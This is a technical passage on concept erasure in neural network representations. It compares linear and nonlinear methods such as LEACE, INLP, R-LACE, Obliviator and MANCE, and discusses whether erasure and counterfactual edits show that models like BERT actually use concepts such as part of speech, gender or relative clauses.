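Erasure can remove too much when features are correlated, but it can also remove too little, and the model may then keep working normally because it still has the information. *LEACE* provides a guarantee for linear predictors and losses that are convex in the prediction, on the distribution of examples used to fit the eraser. The later layers of a network are not linear, choosing the highest-scoring answer does not correspond to a convex loss, and new inputs may differ from the sample. Each of these differences can leave the model with usable information about the concept.

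### Nonlinear information

After INLP, a linear SVM predicted the gender leaning of words from their GloVe vectors no better than chance, but a network with one hidden layer still predicted it with 85.0% accuracy. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues also report that an SVM with a radial basis function kernel, which can draw curved boundaries, did no better than chance on the same vectors. The failure of one nonlinear probe therefore doesn't show that others will fail.

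R-LACE left more nonlinear information about gender than INLP did. After R-LACE removed a single direction from GloVe embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a kernel SVM and a network with 128 hidden units both predicted gender with more than 90% accuracy. INLP removed more directions than linear erasure needed, and the extra ones may have contained some of the information the kernel SVM used. The INLP and R-LACE papers both advise users to pass the edited vectors only to a linear classifier, such as the last layer of a network.

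In the earlier example of concept scrubbing, erasure gave nouns and verbs the same mean but different spreads, and the next layer separated them again by taking an absolute value. A network needs only two hidden units that replace negative numbers with zero to do this:

$$\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x) = |x|.$$

Every transformer layer contains a nonlinear network, the feed-forward block, which multiplies each vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. Attention is nonlinear too, because its weights depend on products of the vectors. Later layers can therefore take information that linear probes miss and make it linearly decodable.

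The 85.0% score does not show that the layers of a given language model pick up the remaining information. The network that achieved this score learned its weights from the edited vectors and their gender labels. A frozen language model learned its weights from unedited vectors and a different task, so its layers will pick up the remaining information only if their existing computations happen to respond to it.

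### Recovery by later layers

Elazar and colleagues tested whether BERT's later layers recover a concept erased from an earlier one. They erased the concept from one layer, ran the remaining layers on the edited vectors, and trained new linear probes on each later layer. When the target word was visible and they erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers scored only 5.72 to 12.69 percentage points lower than on unedited BERT. When they erased it from a layer in the second part of the network, scores dropped by 16.57 to 46.39 points.

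Hiding the target word reversed the pattern, so later layers recovered less after early erasure than after late erasure. After erasure at the second layer, later probes scored between 32.7% and 42.1%, compared with 31.8% for always guessing the most common label.

BERT had several possible ways to recover part of speech, and not all of them depend on nonlinear traces in the edited vector. A visible word's identity largely determines its part of speech, so if a later layer can still identify a word as "and", it can also classify it as a conjunction. This may be why recovery from early erasure was much better when the word was visible. Neighbouring words can also provide the information. INLP removes linearly decodable information about a word's own part of speech from its vector, but the vector for "the" can still indicate that a noun or adjective probably comes next, and attention can pass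 this on. Elazar and colleagues also left BERT's special markers, such as the one at the start of the text, unedited.

The experiment doesn't separate these routes, but any of them could produce a misleading null result.

Concept scrubbing erases the concept at every layer, so later layers cannot keep a linear copy that they have rebuilt. It does not show how much the model uses nonlinear information along the way. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* argues that this information had a negligible effect for syntax in its translation and parsing models. After scrubbing, a linear probe on the encoder's final layer labelled every word correctly in 0% of test sentences in nearly all settings, and in at most 9.7% in any setting.

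This measure is too strict to support the claim by itself. A probe that labelled 60% of words correctly, with independent errors, would get a whole ten-word sentence right less than 1% of the time. If the scrubbing included the final layer, a linear probe there would also have failed, however much nonlinear information remained. The paper's other argument is more relevant. It uses the models' performance after all syntactic information was removed to infer that most of the syntax they use is linearly encoded.

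### A linear output layer can still reveal the concept

Erasing a concept at the last layer may not fully avoid the problem. Only the output layer remains, and it computes its scores linearly, which Elazar and colleagues relied on when they interpreted BERT's null results for phrase boundaries. But choosing the answer with the highest score is a nonlinear step, and *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* examines when that choice can reveal an erased concept.

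Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the answers of a linear classifier with only two possible answers cannot reveal a concept that linear probes fail to recover. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when $\theta \cdot h + \phi > 0$ and "no" otherwise, and someone tries to guess a person's gender from the answer alone. They can guess the same gender every time, or guess one gender for "yes" and the other for "no". The second strategy uses the same flat boundary as the original classifier, so it is itself a linear classifier for gender and can't beat chance if no linear classifier can.

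The argument also limits how much the answers can differ between groups. If women and men are equally common, guessing "woman" after every "yes" is right with probability

$$\tfrac12 P(\text{yes} \mid \text{woman}) + \tfrac12 P(\text{no} \mid \text{man}) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big[P(\text{yes} \mid \text{woman}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{man})\big].$$

If no linear classifier has accuracy above $\tfrac12 + \varepsilon$, the difference in brackets is at most $2\varepsilon$. Reversing the guesses gives the same limit in the other direction. For example, if the best linear classifier is 52% accurate, the shares of women and men who receive a "yes" differ by at most four percentage points. This holds no matter how unevenly the two genders are spread across the correct answers.

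The proof needs a limit on accuracy, but LEACE only guarantees equal class means. In an earlier example, a new logistic probe learned nothing from a linearly guarded feature, although a frozen classifier that checks the feature's sign would identify the class 90% of the time. A model's output layer can therefore still use a concept after every newly trained probe has failed. This is one possible explanation for why a RoBERTa model still answered 78.2% of questions correctly after Rozanova and colleagues erased the correct answer from its vectors.

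With more than two answers, the choice can reveal everything. Suppose equally many people have each of four representations: $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ for women, and $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ for men. Both genders have a mean of $(0, 0)$, so gender is linearly guarded. (A line that cuts off one corner would still be right 75% of the time, because the guarantee is again about loss and not accuracy.) Now take a classifier with four possible answers and the weights

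$$\theta_1 = \alpha(1, 1), \quad \theta_2 = \alpha(-1, 1), \quad \theta_3 = \alpha(-1, -1), \quad \theta_4 = \alpha(1, -1),$$

where $\alpha$ is any positive number. The point $(1, 1)$ gets scores of $2\alpha$, $0$, $-2\alpha$ and $0$, so the classifier gives the first answer. The other three points likewise each get the answer for their own quadrant. Answers 1 and 3 always mean "woman", and answers 2 and 4 always mean "man".

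Each score is a linear function of the representation, so no linear predictor can predict gender from the scores with a lower loss than a constant. But the softmax function, which turns the scores into probabilities, is nonlinear, so the probabilities can still reveal gender. With $\alpha = 3$, softmax gives the correct quadrant a probability of 99.5%. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise the example to any set of flat boundaries that divide the space into regions that each contain a single gender. A softmax classifier with enough possible answers can then reveal gender almost perfectly.

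Ravfogel and colleagues tested both cases on BERT's vectors for the biographies, using R-LACE to erase gender. Newly trained linear classifiers then predicted gender at most two percentage points more accurately than always guessing the majority gender. For 15 random pairs of occupations, the predictions of ordinary classifiers trained to tell the two occupations apart revealed little about gender. Binary classifiers built to reveal gender leaked more, though less than they did with the unedited vectors. The researchers attribute this leak to R-LACE's imperfect performance on held-out data.

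They then allowed up to 64 possible answers and found that between four and eight were enough to recover almost all the information about gender. This shows that some labelling of the biographies reveals gender, but not that ordinary occupation classifiers would produce it. They found the labelling by training one softmax classifier to feed a second classifier that predicted gender. Together, the two classifiers amount to a small nonlinear probe with four to eight hidden units, much like the network that recovered gender from GloVe.

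BERT's output layer chooses among about 30,000 words and word fragments, so the linearity of its scores does not by itself rule out that phrase boundaries influence the choice.

### Differences within groups

*Null It Out* warns that gender can be undetectable across all the biographies but detectable among those of nurses. A study by He and colleagues measured this kind of leakage in the vectors that image models produce. Their main case used 19,237 chest radiographs from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the concept to erase was the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient has had invasive treatment. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one.

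This association makes it impossible to hide the tube completely from linear probes while keeping a linear signal for the diagnosis. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with a pneumothorax and 0 for the others, whether or not there is a tube. The score then averages 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without, so it partly predicts whether a tube is present. Linear guardedness requires the two averages to be equal. Lowering the score of every image with a tube by 0.77 would achieve that, but among patients with the same diagnosis, a lower score would then indicate a tube. LEACE produced the same kind of shift in the earlier example of two features that agree 80% of the time.

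The general proof splits the covariance between the representation and the concept into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h, Z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1 - \rho_0)(m_1 - m_0).$$

Here $q$ is the share of images with a pneumothorax, and subscripts 0 and 1 mark the groups of images without and with one. Within each group, $c$ is the covariance between the representation and the tube label, $\rho$ is the share of images with a tube, and $m$ is the average representation. Erasure sets the left side to zero. If tubes are more common in one group and the groups' average representations still differ, the last term is not zero, so $c_0$ or $c_1$ must be nonzero to cancel it. Tube status then remains linearly readable within at least one group.

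The concept can leak within groups even when it isn't associated with the task label. If male and female nurses differ in one direction and male and female surgeons differ in the opposite direction, the differences can cancel in the overall averages. He et al. give a more extreme case in which the task label and the concept are independent coin flips and the representation records only whether they match. No classifier, linear or nonlinear, can learn anything about the concept from this representation alone, but anyone who also knows the task label can work out the concept exactly.

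The experiment fitted LEACE to images from one group of patients, trained attackers to detect the tube from the edited vectors of a second group, and tested the attackers on a third. The attackers were a logistic regression and a small neural network. The table gives their AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing. In the within-diagnosis tests, the attackers were also given the diagnosis, and the comparison covered only images with the same diagnosis.

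| Test | Unedited | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| All images, better attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 |
| Within diagnosis, better attacker | 0.870 | 0.771 |
| Within diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 |

An attacker with an AUROC of 0.804 across all patients could still have learned something beyond the diagnosis, even though guessing from the diagnosis alone would give 0.886. In about four fifths of the pairs behind the overall AUROC, the two patients have different diagnoses, so this figure is a poor measure of how well the attacker ranks patients who share one. Equal class means also do not force the AUROC of every linear score to 0.5, as an earlier example showed.

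Some of the leakage within groups came from fitting LEACE to different patients from those tested. When He and colleagues fitted it to the same vectors they tested, the logistic regression's AUROC fell to 0.564 among patients without a pneumothorax and 0.530 among those with one. Linear classifiers could therefore still recover a small amount of information. The neural network still scored 0.740, so most of the remaining information was nonlinear.

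Their second dataset, CelebA, contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. They tested 85 pairs of attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones, on four image models. After LEACE, the better attacker's AUROC within task groups averaged between 0.860 and 0.900, depending on the model. The attackers kept at least 91.5% of their original advantage over guessing. A neural network that was not given the task label did about as well across all images, scoring between 0.863 and 0.903, so almost all of what remained was ordinary nonlinear information.

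The linear part was larger for more strongly associated attributes. On vectors from the image model CLIP, a logistic regression given the task label averaged 0.579 over all pairs and 0.619 over the most strongly associated third. Pont and Garth also trained separate linear probes within each task class and found that low overall leakage does not generally imply low leakage within classes.

A version of LEACE proposed by He and colleagues removes the concept's mean differences within each task group. This removes at most two directions when both labels are binary. When fitted to the radiographs used for testing, it reduced the logistic regression's AUROC to 0.502 and 0.483 in the two diagnosis groups, but the neural network still scored 0.655. This version is designed to leave the overall association between tube and diagnosis readable, so it would fail the usual check that a new probe scores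 no better than chance on the whole dataset.

### Information that returns in new data

An eraser equalises the class means only in the sample it was fitted to. On CelebA, a linear attacker tested on photographs of other people after LEACE had an average AUROC between 0.538 and 0.554, slightly better than guessing. *When a Conceptor Complement Becomes Gain* (2026) found much more information left after erasing a concept from the internal vectors of language models. It tested new linear probes on held-out data, where guessing scores 0.5. In its two test cases, the probes scored 0.663 and 0.730 after LEACE removed one direction, and 0.669 and 0.752 after INLP removed 20. Removing random directions instead left the scores between 0.89 and 0.93, so both methods had partly worked.

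He and colleagues estimate how much of a two-label concept an eraser will miss in new data. Rescale the $d$ features so that they are uncorrelated and have a variance of about 1 within each class. Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the class means. From $n$ examples, a share $p$ of which have the concept, the researcher obtains an estimate $\hat\delta = \delta + \xi$, where each coordinate of the error $\xi$ has a variance of about $1/(np(1-p))$. The eraser removes the direction of $\hat\delta$. Since $\delta = \hat\delta - \xi$, the part of the true difference that survives is the part of $-\xi$ perpendicular to $\hat\delta$. When the concept's signal is strong compared with the error, the squared length of this part is approximately

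$$\frac{d-1}{n\,p(1-p)}.$$

The length of $\delta$ does not appear in the formula, so a very prominent concept leaves about as much behind as a moderately prominent one. With 768 features, two equally common classes and 10,000 examples, the class means still differ by about 0.55 standard deviations. A probe using the right direction could reach an AUROC of about 0.65. With 100,000 examples, the difference falls to 0.18 standard deviations and the AUROC to 0.55. Real probes do worse because they must estimate the direction from limited data.

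Rare labels need many more examples. If only 1% of words have a label, a difference of about 0.88 standard deviations remains even with 100,000 words. In the radiographs, each eraser learned from only about 100 images with a tube but no pneumothorax, which He and colleagues blame for some of the leakage in new patients.

These estimates assume that the new data come from the same distribution as the sample. *Null It Out* makes the same assumption and warns that it is hard to satisfy in practice. An eraser fitted to news articles could miss much more of the concept in novels.

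### What remains when the model's behaviour does not change

If a model performs as well after erasure as before, it may not need the concept, or it may be using information the eraser left behind. Linear information left by sampling error is the easiest to rule out. A researcher who has labels for the test inputs can fit the eraser directly to them, as He and colleagues did in their follow-up, so that every linear score has the same mean for each class on those inputs. Training and testing new probes on separate examples doesn't equalize these means, but it does show how much linear information would remain in new data.

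When a concept is erased at an earlier layer, the researcher also needs to run linear probes on the layers after it. If those probes recover the concept, the null result shows only that a linearly readable copy at the edited layer is unnecessary. If they fail at every later layer, the null result is stronger evidence that the concept itself is unnecessary, though those layers could still be using it in a nonlinear form.

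Both checks can give good results even when the edited vector still leaks information about the concept within groups. A model that can get a patient's diagnosis from another part of its input could combine that diagnosis with the edited vector to predict whether there is a tube. Probing for the tube separately within each diagnosis would reveal the linear part of this information, but the researcher first has to know which groups the model uses.

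The type of classifier also affects whether a result looks null. After LEACE erased chest tubes from the radiograph vectors, the AUROC for pneumothorax fell from 0.907 to 0.731 with a newly trained linear classifier, but only from 0.918 to 0.897 with a newly trained neural network. The first result suggests that the diagnosis depends heavily on the tube, while the second suggests that it hardly does. The results differ because the network could recover information about the diagnosis from the same edited vectors that LEACE had hidden from linear classifiers.

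*A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* reports a null result that would have been misleading on its own. The model estimates a galaxy's redshift, a proxy for its distance, from brightness measurements and images. In its first block, one attention head encoded the galaxy's spatial extent better than any other, but disabling it had a negligible effect on the estimates. Replacing each image with a compact blob of the same brightness reduced the share of redshift variation the model explained from 93.1% to 55.6%, well below the 86.9% it explained without any image. The model did use spatial extent, but the information was spread across several heads, so disabling one had little effect.

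The phrase-boundary results for BERT have no such independent check, so the model's output layer may still have used boundary information in a form that the probes could not detect.

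## Can nonlinear erasure remove what remains?

LEACE makes the class means equal, but a nonlinear probe can use any other difference between the classes. Removing every difference means making the representation statistically independent of the concept, so that its distribution is the same for every value of the concept. Nothing computed from that representation alone, by a linear probe or by the later layers of a language model, can predict the concept better than guessing.

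Independence is a much stronger requirement than equal means, because distributions with the same mean can still differ in infinitely many ways. Suppose a feature is $1$ or $-1$ for nouns, equally often. For verbs it is $0$ three quarters of the time and otherwise $2$ or $-2$, equally often. Both classes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so even a logistic probe given both the feature and its square learns nothing, although the absolute value always identifies the class. Independence is also harder to check. A researcher can compute class means directly from a sample, but no sample of 768-dimensional vectors is large enough to compare two distributions in every respect.

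### Kernelised erasure

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues extended the R-LACE game to nonlinear probes. A kernel is a measure of similarity between two vectors that equals the dot product of two longer feature vectors:

$$\kappa(x, y) = \Phi(x) \cdot \Phi(y).$$

If $x$ and $y$ contain two numbers each, the kernel $(x \cdot y + 1)^2$ corresponds to six suitably scaled features: a constant, the two numbers, their squares and their product. A linear probe on these features has a curved boundary in the original space. The Gaussian kernel, $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x - y\rVert^2)$, corresponds to infinitely many features.

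The method approximates a kernel's features with 1,024 numbers and uses R-LACE to remove one direction from them. It then trains a network to turn each original vector into a new one whose features resemble the projected features. Before the edit, classifiers using any of the kernels could predict gender from GloVe embeddings with more than 99% accuracy. After it, classifiers using the same kernel and settings as the edit averaged 59% accuracy for polynomial kernels, 69% for Gaussian kernels and 75% for Laplace kernels.

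The protection did not extend to other probes. A polynomial kernel with different settings recovered gender with 98% accuracy, and a network with one hidden layer recovered it with 97% accuracy, whichever kernel was used for the erasure. Combining all the kernels did not help.

Ravfogel and colleagues explain that each kernel and choice of settings defines different features, so hiding gender in one set of features need not hide it in another. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, add that the projection stops only linear probes on the kernel's features, so a nonlinear probe may still recover the concept from them.

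In principle, a Gaussian kernel could avoid both problems, because two distributions with the same average Gaussian features are identical. But the Gaussian features of any vector have length one, and the projection usually shortens them. No vector then has exactly the projected features, so the network that maps back to the original space can only approximate them.

### Matching distributions with a projection

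Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, use this property of Gaussian kernels more directly. Their method, LEOPARD, searches for an orthogonal projection that makes the distributions of the classes as similar as possible. It measures the difference between two classes with the maximum mean discrepancy, whose square is

$$\mathbb{E}[\kappa(a, a')] + \mathbb{E}[\kappa(b, b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[\kappa(a, b)],$$

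where $a$ and $a'$ are random edited vectors from one class, and $b$ and $b'$ are from the other. With a Gaussian kernel, this is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The researcher chooses how many dimensions to keep, and gradient descent finds the projection. The method struggled to remove strong linear signals, so the better version first applies an orthogonal variant of LEACE.

On BERT's vectors for the biographies, keeping 150 of 768 dimensions lowered the accuracy of a nonlinear gender probe from 99.4% to 55.9%, where guessing gives 53.5%. Accuracy at predicting occupations fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered both accuracies to 54.1%. R-LACE had made linear probes fail with almost no loss of occupation accuracy.

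To hide the class completely, a projection has to delete every direction along which the classes differ in any way. Suppose a feature is normally distributed around zero in both classes but varies twice as much in one. A projection can hide this difference only by deleting the feature. Replacing the feature with its sign would also hide the class, since both signs are equally common in each class, and would keep some of the feature's information. Saillenfest and Lemberger acknowledge that strong erasure with a projection often means deleting a large subspace, and suggest combining their objective with nonlinear edits.

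### Obliviator and the cost of erasure

Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, edits the vectors with small neural networks. It measures dependence with the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). This looks for smooth functions of the vector that covary with functions of the concept label, and adds up the squares of the covariances it finds. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true value is zero only if the vector and the concept are independent. Obliviator alternates between two steps:

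1. It trains a network to edit the vectors so that their HSIC with the concept is low but their HSIC with the original vectors stays high. If task labels are available, it also keeps the HSIC with those high.
2. It finds functions of the edited vectors that covary strongly with the original vectors or the task labels but not with the concept. The values of these functions become the input to the next round.

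After each round of editing, Akbari and colleagues measured how accurately new classifiers could predict the concept and the main task. The resulting curve shows how much main-task accuracy falls as concept accuracy is reduced. On three standard datasets, the best earlier method left concept accuracy 8 to 14 percentage points above chance, while Obliviator brought it close to chance on all three. A single round of editing did not reduce it as much.

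These results are more convincing than most because the team reported the highest accuracy from ten attempts to recover the concept, three with neural networks and seven with kernel SVMs. In one of the team's experiments, neural probes alone would have missed information that remained. After a single-round edit with a deeper network, the neural probes scored at chance, but an SVM still scored about 80%. The neural probes did about as well as the SVM when the researchers reduced the number of dimensions, which shows that the information had been present and the probes had failed to learn to extract it.

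How much nonlinear erasure reduces accuracy on other tasks depends on the model and the data. Given occupation labels, Obliviator brought gender accuracy to chance on vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B with only a mild loss of occupation accuracy. In the experiment on tweets, the researchers stopped erasing when a probe could identify the writer's dialect with only 55% accuracy. When the dialects were equally common among happy and sad tweets, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. In the most skewed version of the data, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%.

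Akbari and colleagues attribute the larger loss to skewed samples, which give a biased estimate of the true dependence. But some loss would have occurred even with a perfect estimate. In the skewed data, guessing dialect from sentiment is correct 80% of the time, so a vector independent of dialect cannot fully reveal sentiment.

### What independence preserves

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, measure preservation by reconstruction instead. An encoder maps the representation $h$ to an erased vector $e$, and a decoder is trained to reconstruct $h$ from $e$ and the true concept label $Z$. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the HSIC between $e$ and $Z$. Because the decoder receives $Z$ directly, the encoder can omit the label from $e$ without making reconstruction harder.

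Their main theorem says that if reconstruction is perfect and $e$ is independent of $Z$, then $e$ keeps as much information about $h$ as any deterministic edit that is independent of $Z$ can. The proof is short. Write $I$ for mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another, and $H$ for entropy, the uncertainty about a variable. Because $e$ is computed from $h$ alone,

$$I(h; e) = I(h, Z; e) = I(Z; e) + I(h; e \mid Z) = 0 + H(h \mid Z) - H(h \mid e, Z).$$

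The last term is the uncertainty about $h$ that remains given $e$ and the label. Perfect reconstruction makes it zero, which leaves $H(h \mid Z)$, the largest possible value. The theorem also assumes that $h$ consists of the concept and other content independent of it.

In practice, the method preserved more occupation information than Obliviator did. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, it lowered gender accuracy to about 56% and left occupation accuracy at about 74%. At the same gender accuracy, Obliviator left occupation accuracy at about 56% when it didn't use occupation labels and 61% when it did.

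An edit can satisfy the theorem and still remove more than the concept, as the earlier example of two features that agree 80% of the time shows. The representation is $(p, m)$, where $p$ is the concept and $m$ is the task label, and both are $1$ or $-1$. The product $pm$ records whether they agree. It equals $1$ in 80% of cases whatever the value of $p$, so it is independent of the concept. Together with $p$ it gives back $m$, since $p \cdot pm = m$. The edit that keeps only $pm$ therefore satisfies every condition of the theorem, but $m$ can no longer be recovered without $p$.

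But $m$ cannot be predicted from $pm$ alone. Among the examples where the two features agree, $m$ is $1$ half of the time, and the same is true where they disagree. A classifier that used only $m$ would fall from 100% to 50% accuracy, even after retraining. The theorem guarantees that someone who also has the concept label can recover the rest of the vector, but the classifier doesn't have that label.

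Simai and colleagues tested weaker dependence in a simulation with three hidden features, one of which was related to the concept. A nonlinear probe for the concept stayed near chance at every strength of dependence. The two unrelated features could still be recovered almost perfectly, but the related one became gradually harder to recover as the dependence grew.

### Keeping edits close to natural vectors

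A test of necessity requires putting the edited vector back into the model. Avitan and colleagues point out that Obliviator's output can have a different number of dimensions from the original, in which case the model cannot use it directly. Their method, MANCE, preserves the original dimensions and is designed to keep each edited vector similar to those the model naturally produces.

MANCE trains a nonlinear probe and computes, for each vector, the direction that changes the probe's prediction fastest. It then finds the vector's nearest neighbours in the unedited data and the main directions in which those neighbours vary. It edits the vector using only the part of the probe's direction that lies along these main directions, and limits each step to a fraction of the average distance to the neighbours. The process repeats, with a new probe every eight rounds. The strongest version, MANCE++,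 starts with LEACE and a second projection that removes the two directions along which the classes differ most in their spread.

Avitan and colleagues tested the methods in 119 settings. Thirty-nine used vectors from 13 language models, and the concept to erase was gender, safety, or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The other 80 used images of faces. Each setting had control concepts that the edit was meant to preserve, such as occupation when erasing gender. The table shows the language results when accuracy on the control concept could fall by at most five percentage points. A setting counts as "at chance" if a new nonlinear probe scores within half a point of majority accuracy.

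| Method | Settings within the damage limit | At chance | Average accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 39 | 5 | 18.6 points |
| Obliviator | 39 | 13 | 4.0 points |
| MANCE++ without the neighbour constraint | 32 | 11 | 10.0 points |
| MANCE++ | 38 | 34 | 0.0 points |

The third row suggests that staying close to natural vectors accounts for much of the improvement. MANCE++ had the largest advantage over Obliviator for gender, which is strongly related to occupation. For gender, MANCE++ reached chance on 12 of the 13 models and Obliviator on none.

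The results in the last column are probably too good because, for each method that works in rounds, the researchers reported the round that came closest to chance on the test data. They also measured what was left with only one type of neural probe, similar to those MANCE trains against. Kernelised erasure also looked successful against the probe it was designed to defeat, and Akbari and colleagues found an edit that defeated neural probes but not an SVM. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that their results come from a fixed probe and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable. The damage limit covers only the control concepts they chose.

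### Is general erasure intractable?

*LEACE* conjectures that no computationally feasible method can hide a concept from every nonlinear probe without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data were generated. It argues that erasing a concept is probably at least as hard as reading it, which can be extremely hard. For example, if part of the vector contains the concept in encrypted form, that part looks random without the key. Every probe that a researcher could realistically train would fail, so an eraser that relies on such probes would leave the encrypted copy in place for anyone with the key to read. Deleting everything that looks random would remove the copy, but also any other information stored there.

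Simai and colleagues' theorem does not contradict this. It describes what a perfect edit would preserve, but gives no way to find one or to confirm that an edit is perfect. They acknowledge that training may not reach the ideal conditions. Akbari and colleagues also describe a guarantee for optimal nonlinear erasure as an open problem. The experiments show that current methods can remove most of what standard nonlinear probes can read for concepts such as gender and dialect, sometimes with only modest side effects, but these experiments could not have detected an encrypted copy.

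This worst case matters less for a test of necessity than for a privacy guarantee, because the test only concerns whether the rest of the model can use the concept. The rest of the model could use an encrypted copy only if it had also learned to decrypt it during training. But the probes must be at least as capable as the layers that follow the edit. That is a modest requirement at BERT's last layer, where only the output component remains. At an early layer of a large language model, a probe with two hidden layers is a poor substitute for the dozens of layers that follow.

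### Nonlinear erasure as a test of necessity

The erasure experiments with LEOPARD, Obliviator, MANCE, and the method from Simai and colleagues all trained new classifiers on the edited vectors, so none tests what information the original model needed.

If someone put the edited vectors back into the model and its behaviour did not change, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not use the concept than the same result after linear erasure. BERT's phrase boundaries are a good candidate for this test. If BERT predicted words equally well after an edit that also stopped a wide range of nonlinear probes from detecting the boundaries, it would be much less plausible that the output component uses boundary information in a nonlinear form.

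A drop in performance would be harder to interpret. LEOPARD deleted 618 of BERT's 768 dimensions to bring gender prediction close to chance, and Elazar and colleagues had found that deleting fewer directions at random badly damages BERT. It isn't clear what the random control should be for edits made by a neural network. Erasing randomly shuffled labels would not work well with a method based on HSIC, because the vectors are already almost independent of such labels and the eraser would have little to remove. MANCE's small steps should reduce the risk that the model fails merely because its input looks unnatural, but this has to be checked on the model's own behaviour.

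Correlated features remain a problem even if the edit is perfect. The edit that keeps only $pm$ removes all information about $m$, so retraining the classifier without the labels no longer reveals the error, although it did with LEACE. The gold-label control still does not detect the error, because supplying $p$ restores perfect accuracy.

Simai and colleagues' erased vector also can't go directly back into the model, because the encoder maps it to a different space. Their decoder can turn it into an ordinary representation, but only if the researcher supplies a value for the concept. The edit then replaces the concept's value instead of deleting it.

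## Does changing a concept's value give better evidence than deleting it?

Simai and colleagues' decoder needs a value for the concept, so it can only swap one value for another. Linear methods can make the same kind of edit, called a counterfactual edit, with a projection. For example, a researcher can change a word's representation from singular to plural, then check whether the rest of the model treats the word as plural.

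### One formula for both edits

Let $P$ be the orthogonal projection that removes the concept subspace. It splits each representation into a part outside the subspace, $Ph$, and a part inside it, $(I-P)h$. Both edits keep the first part and replace the second:

$$h \;\longrightarrow\; Ph + (I-P)a.$$

Deletion sets $a$ to 0, or sometimes to the mean of all the representations. To make every word plural, the researcher sets $a$ to the mean representation of plural words.

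The two sets of edited vectors differ only by a constant, so it would be equally hard to recover the original labels from either set with a new linear probe. But that constant can make the model's frozen layers respond very differently to the two sets.

Suppose the subspace has one dimension, in which singular nouns have values near 2 and plural nouns near 6, and a later layer treats any value above 4 as plural. Deletion gives every noun a value of 0, which no real noun has and which the layer treats as singular. If singular and plural nouns are equally common, replacing each value with the overall mean gives every noun a value of 4, which no real noun has either. Changing a singular noun's value to 6 gives the layer a value typical of plural nouns, which it was trained to handle.

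Davies and Khakzar (2024) discuss a similar choice in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. To switch off part of a network, they prefer replacing its output with an average rather than zero, because later parts may rely on the usual value as a constant offset. The example above shows that an average can still be unnatural when the values fall into separate clusters.

A counterfactual edit can also produce unusual vectors. If the edit changes a noun's number from singular to plural, the rest of the vector still comes from the singular noun and may contain features that rarely occur with plural nouns.

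The main advantage of changing a concept's value over deleting it is that the change should cause a particular error if the model uses the concept. Deletion should only make the model do worse, and almost any damage can do that. Suppose a model has to choose between "walk" and "walks", and singular and plural subjects are equally common. Without any information about grammatical number, it would get about half of the verbs right. If it relies on number and receives the wrong value, it should get nearly all of them wrong. General damage might make it always choose "walks", but it would still be right for every singular subject. Getting nearly all verbs wrong for both singular and plural subjects is much harder to explain as general damage.

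### Relative clauses and verb agreement

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations on Agreement Prediction* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) describes an early test of this kind, which used subspaces found by INLP. The test had BERT fill the gap in sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The right answer is "is", because the verb's subject is "the skater". The words "the officers love" are a relative clause describing "the skater". If BERT wrongly treated the missing verb as part of that clause, it should favour "are", to agree with "officers".

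Their method, AlterRep, takes eight orthogonal INLP directions $w_1, \dots, w_8$, each of length one, and applies

$$h \;\longrightarrow\; Ph \pm \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{8} \lvert w_i \cdot h\rvert\, w_i.$$

The plus sign makes all eight probes classify the word as inside a relative clause, and the minus sign makes them classify it as outside. With $\alpha = 0$, the edit is ordinary deletion. With $\alpha = 1$, each component either stays the same or changes sign. The main experiments used $\alpha = 4$, which also makes each component four times as large. Unlike inserting a class mean, this edit preserves the relative sizes of the components, which may leave traces of the original value.

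The training data covered five types of relative clause, with 4,800 sentences each, and included similar sentences without relative clauses. For example, "book" is inside a relative clause in "My cousin that liked the book hated movies" but not in "My cousin liked the book and hated movies". Including both kinds of sentence made it harder for the probes to succeed by recognising particular words. All the verbs were in the past tense so that the directions would be unlikely to include information about whether a verb was singular or plural.

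For the test, the researchers hid "is" or "are", edited the hidden word's vector at one layer, and ran the remaining layers as usual. They measured error as the wrong form's share of the probability BERT gave to the two forms. They made three predictions:

- When the nouns inside and outside the clause differ in number, the "inside" edit should raise the error and the "outside" edit should lower it.
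- Neither edit should matter when the two nouns have the same number, or when the sentence has no relative clause.
- If BERT represents all relative clauses in a shared way, directions learned from one type should also work on the others.

In sentences where the nouns differed, the standard BERT model's error was 8% before any edit. The "inside" edit raised it at layers 5 to 8, by as much as 14 percentage points at layer 7. The "outside" edit lowered it by at most 2 points, which was within the margin of error, but an initial error of 8% left little room for improvement. Among sentences BERT had originally got wrong, the "outside" edit lowered the error by up to 16 points. That subset exaggerates the benefit of any edit, because even damage that pushed the probabilities towards 50% would lower the error.

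The other two predictions also held. The edits had no significant effect in sentences where relative clauses should not matter, and directions learned from other types of clause had similar but smaller effects. Edits to ten random subspaces sometimes changed the error slightly, but not in the predicted pattern.

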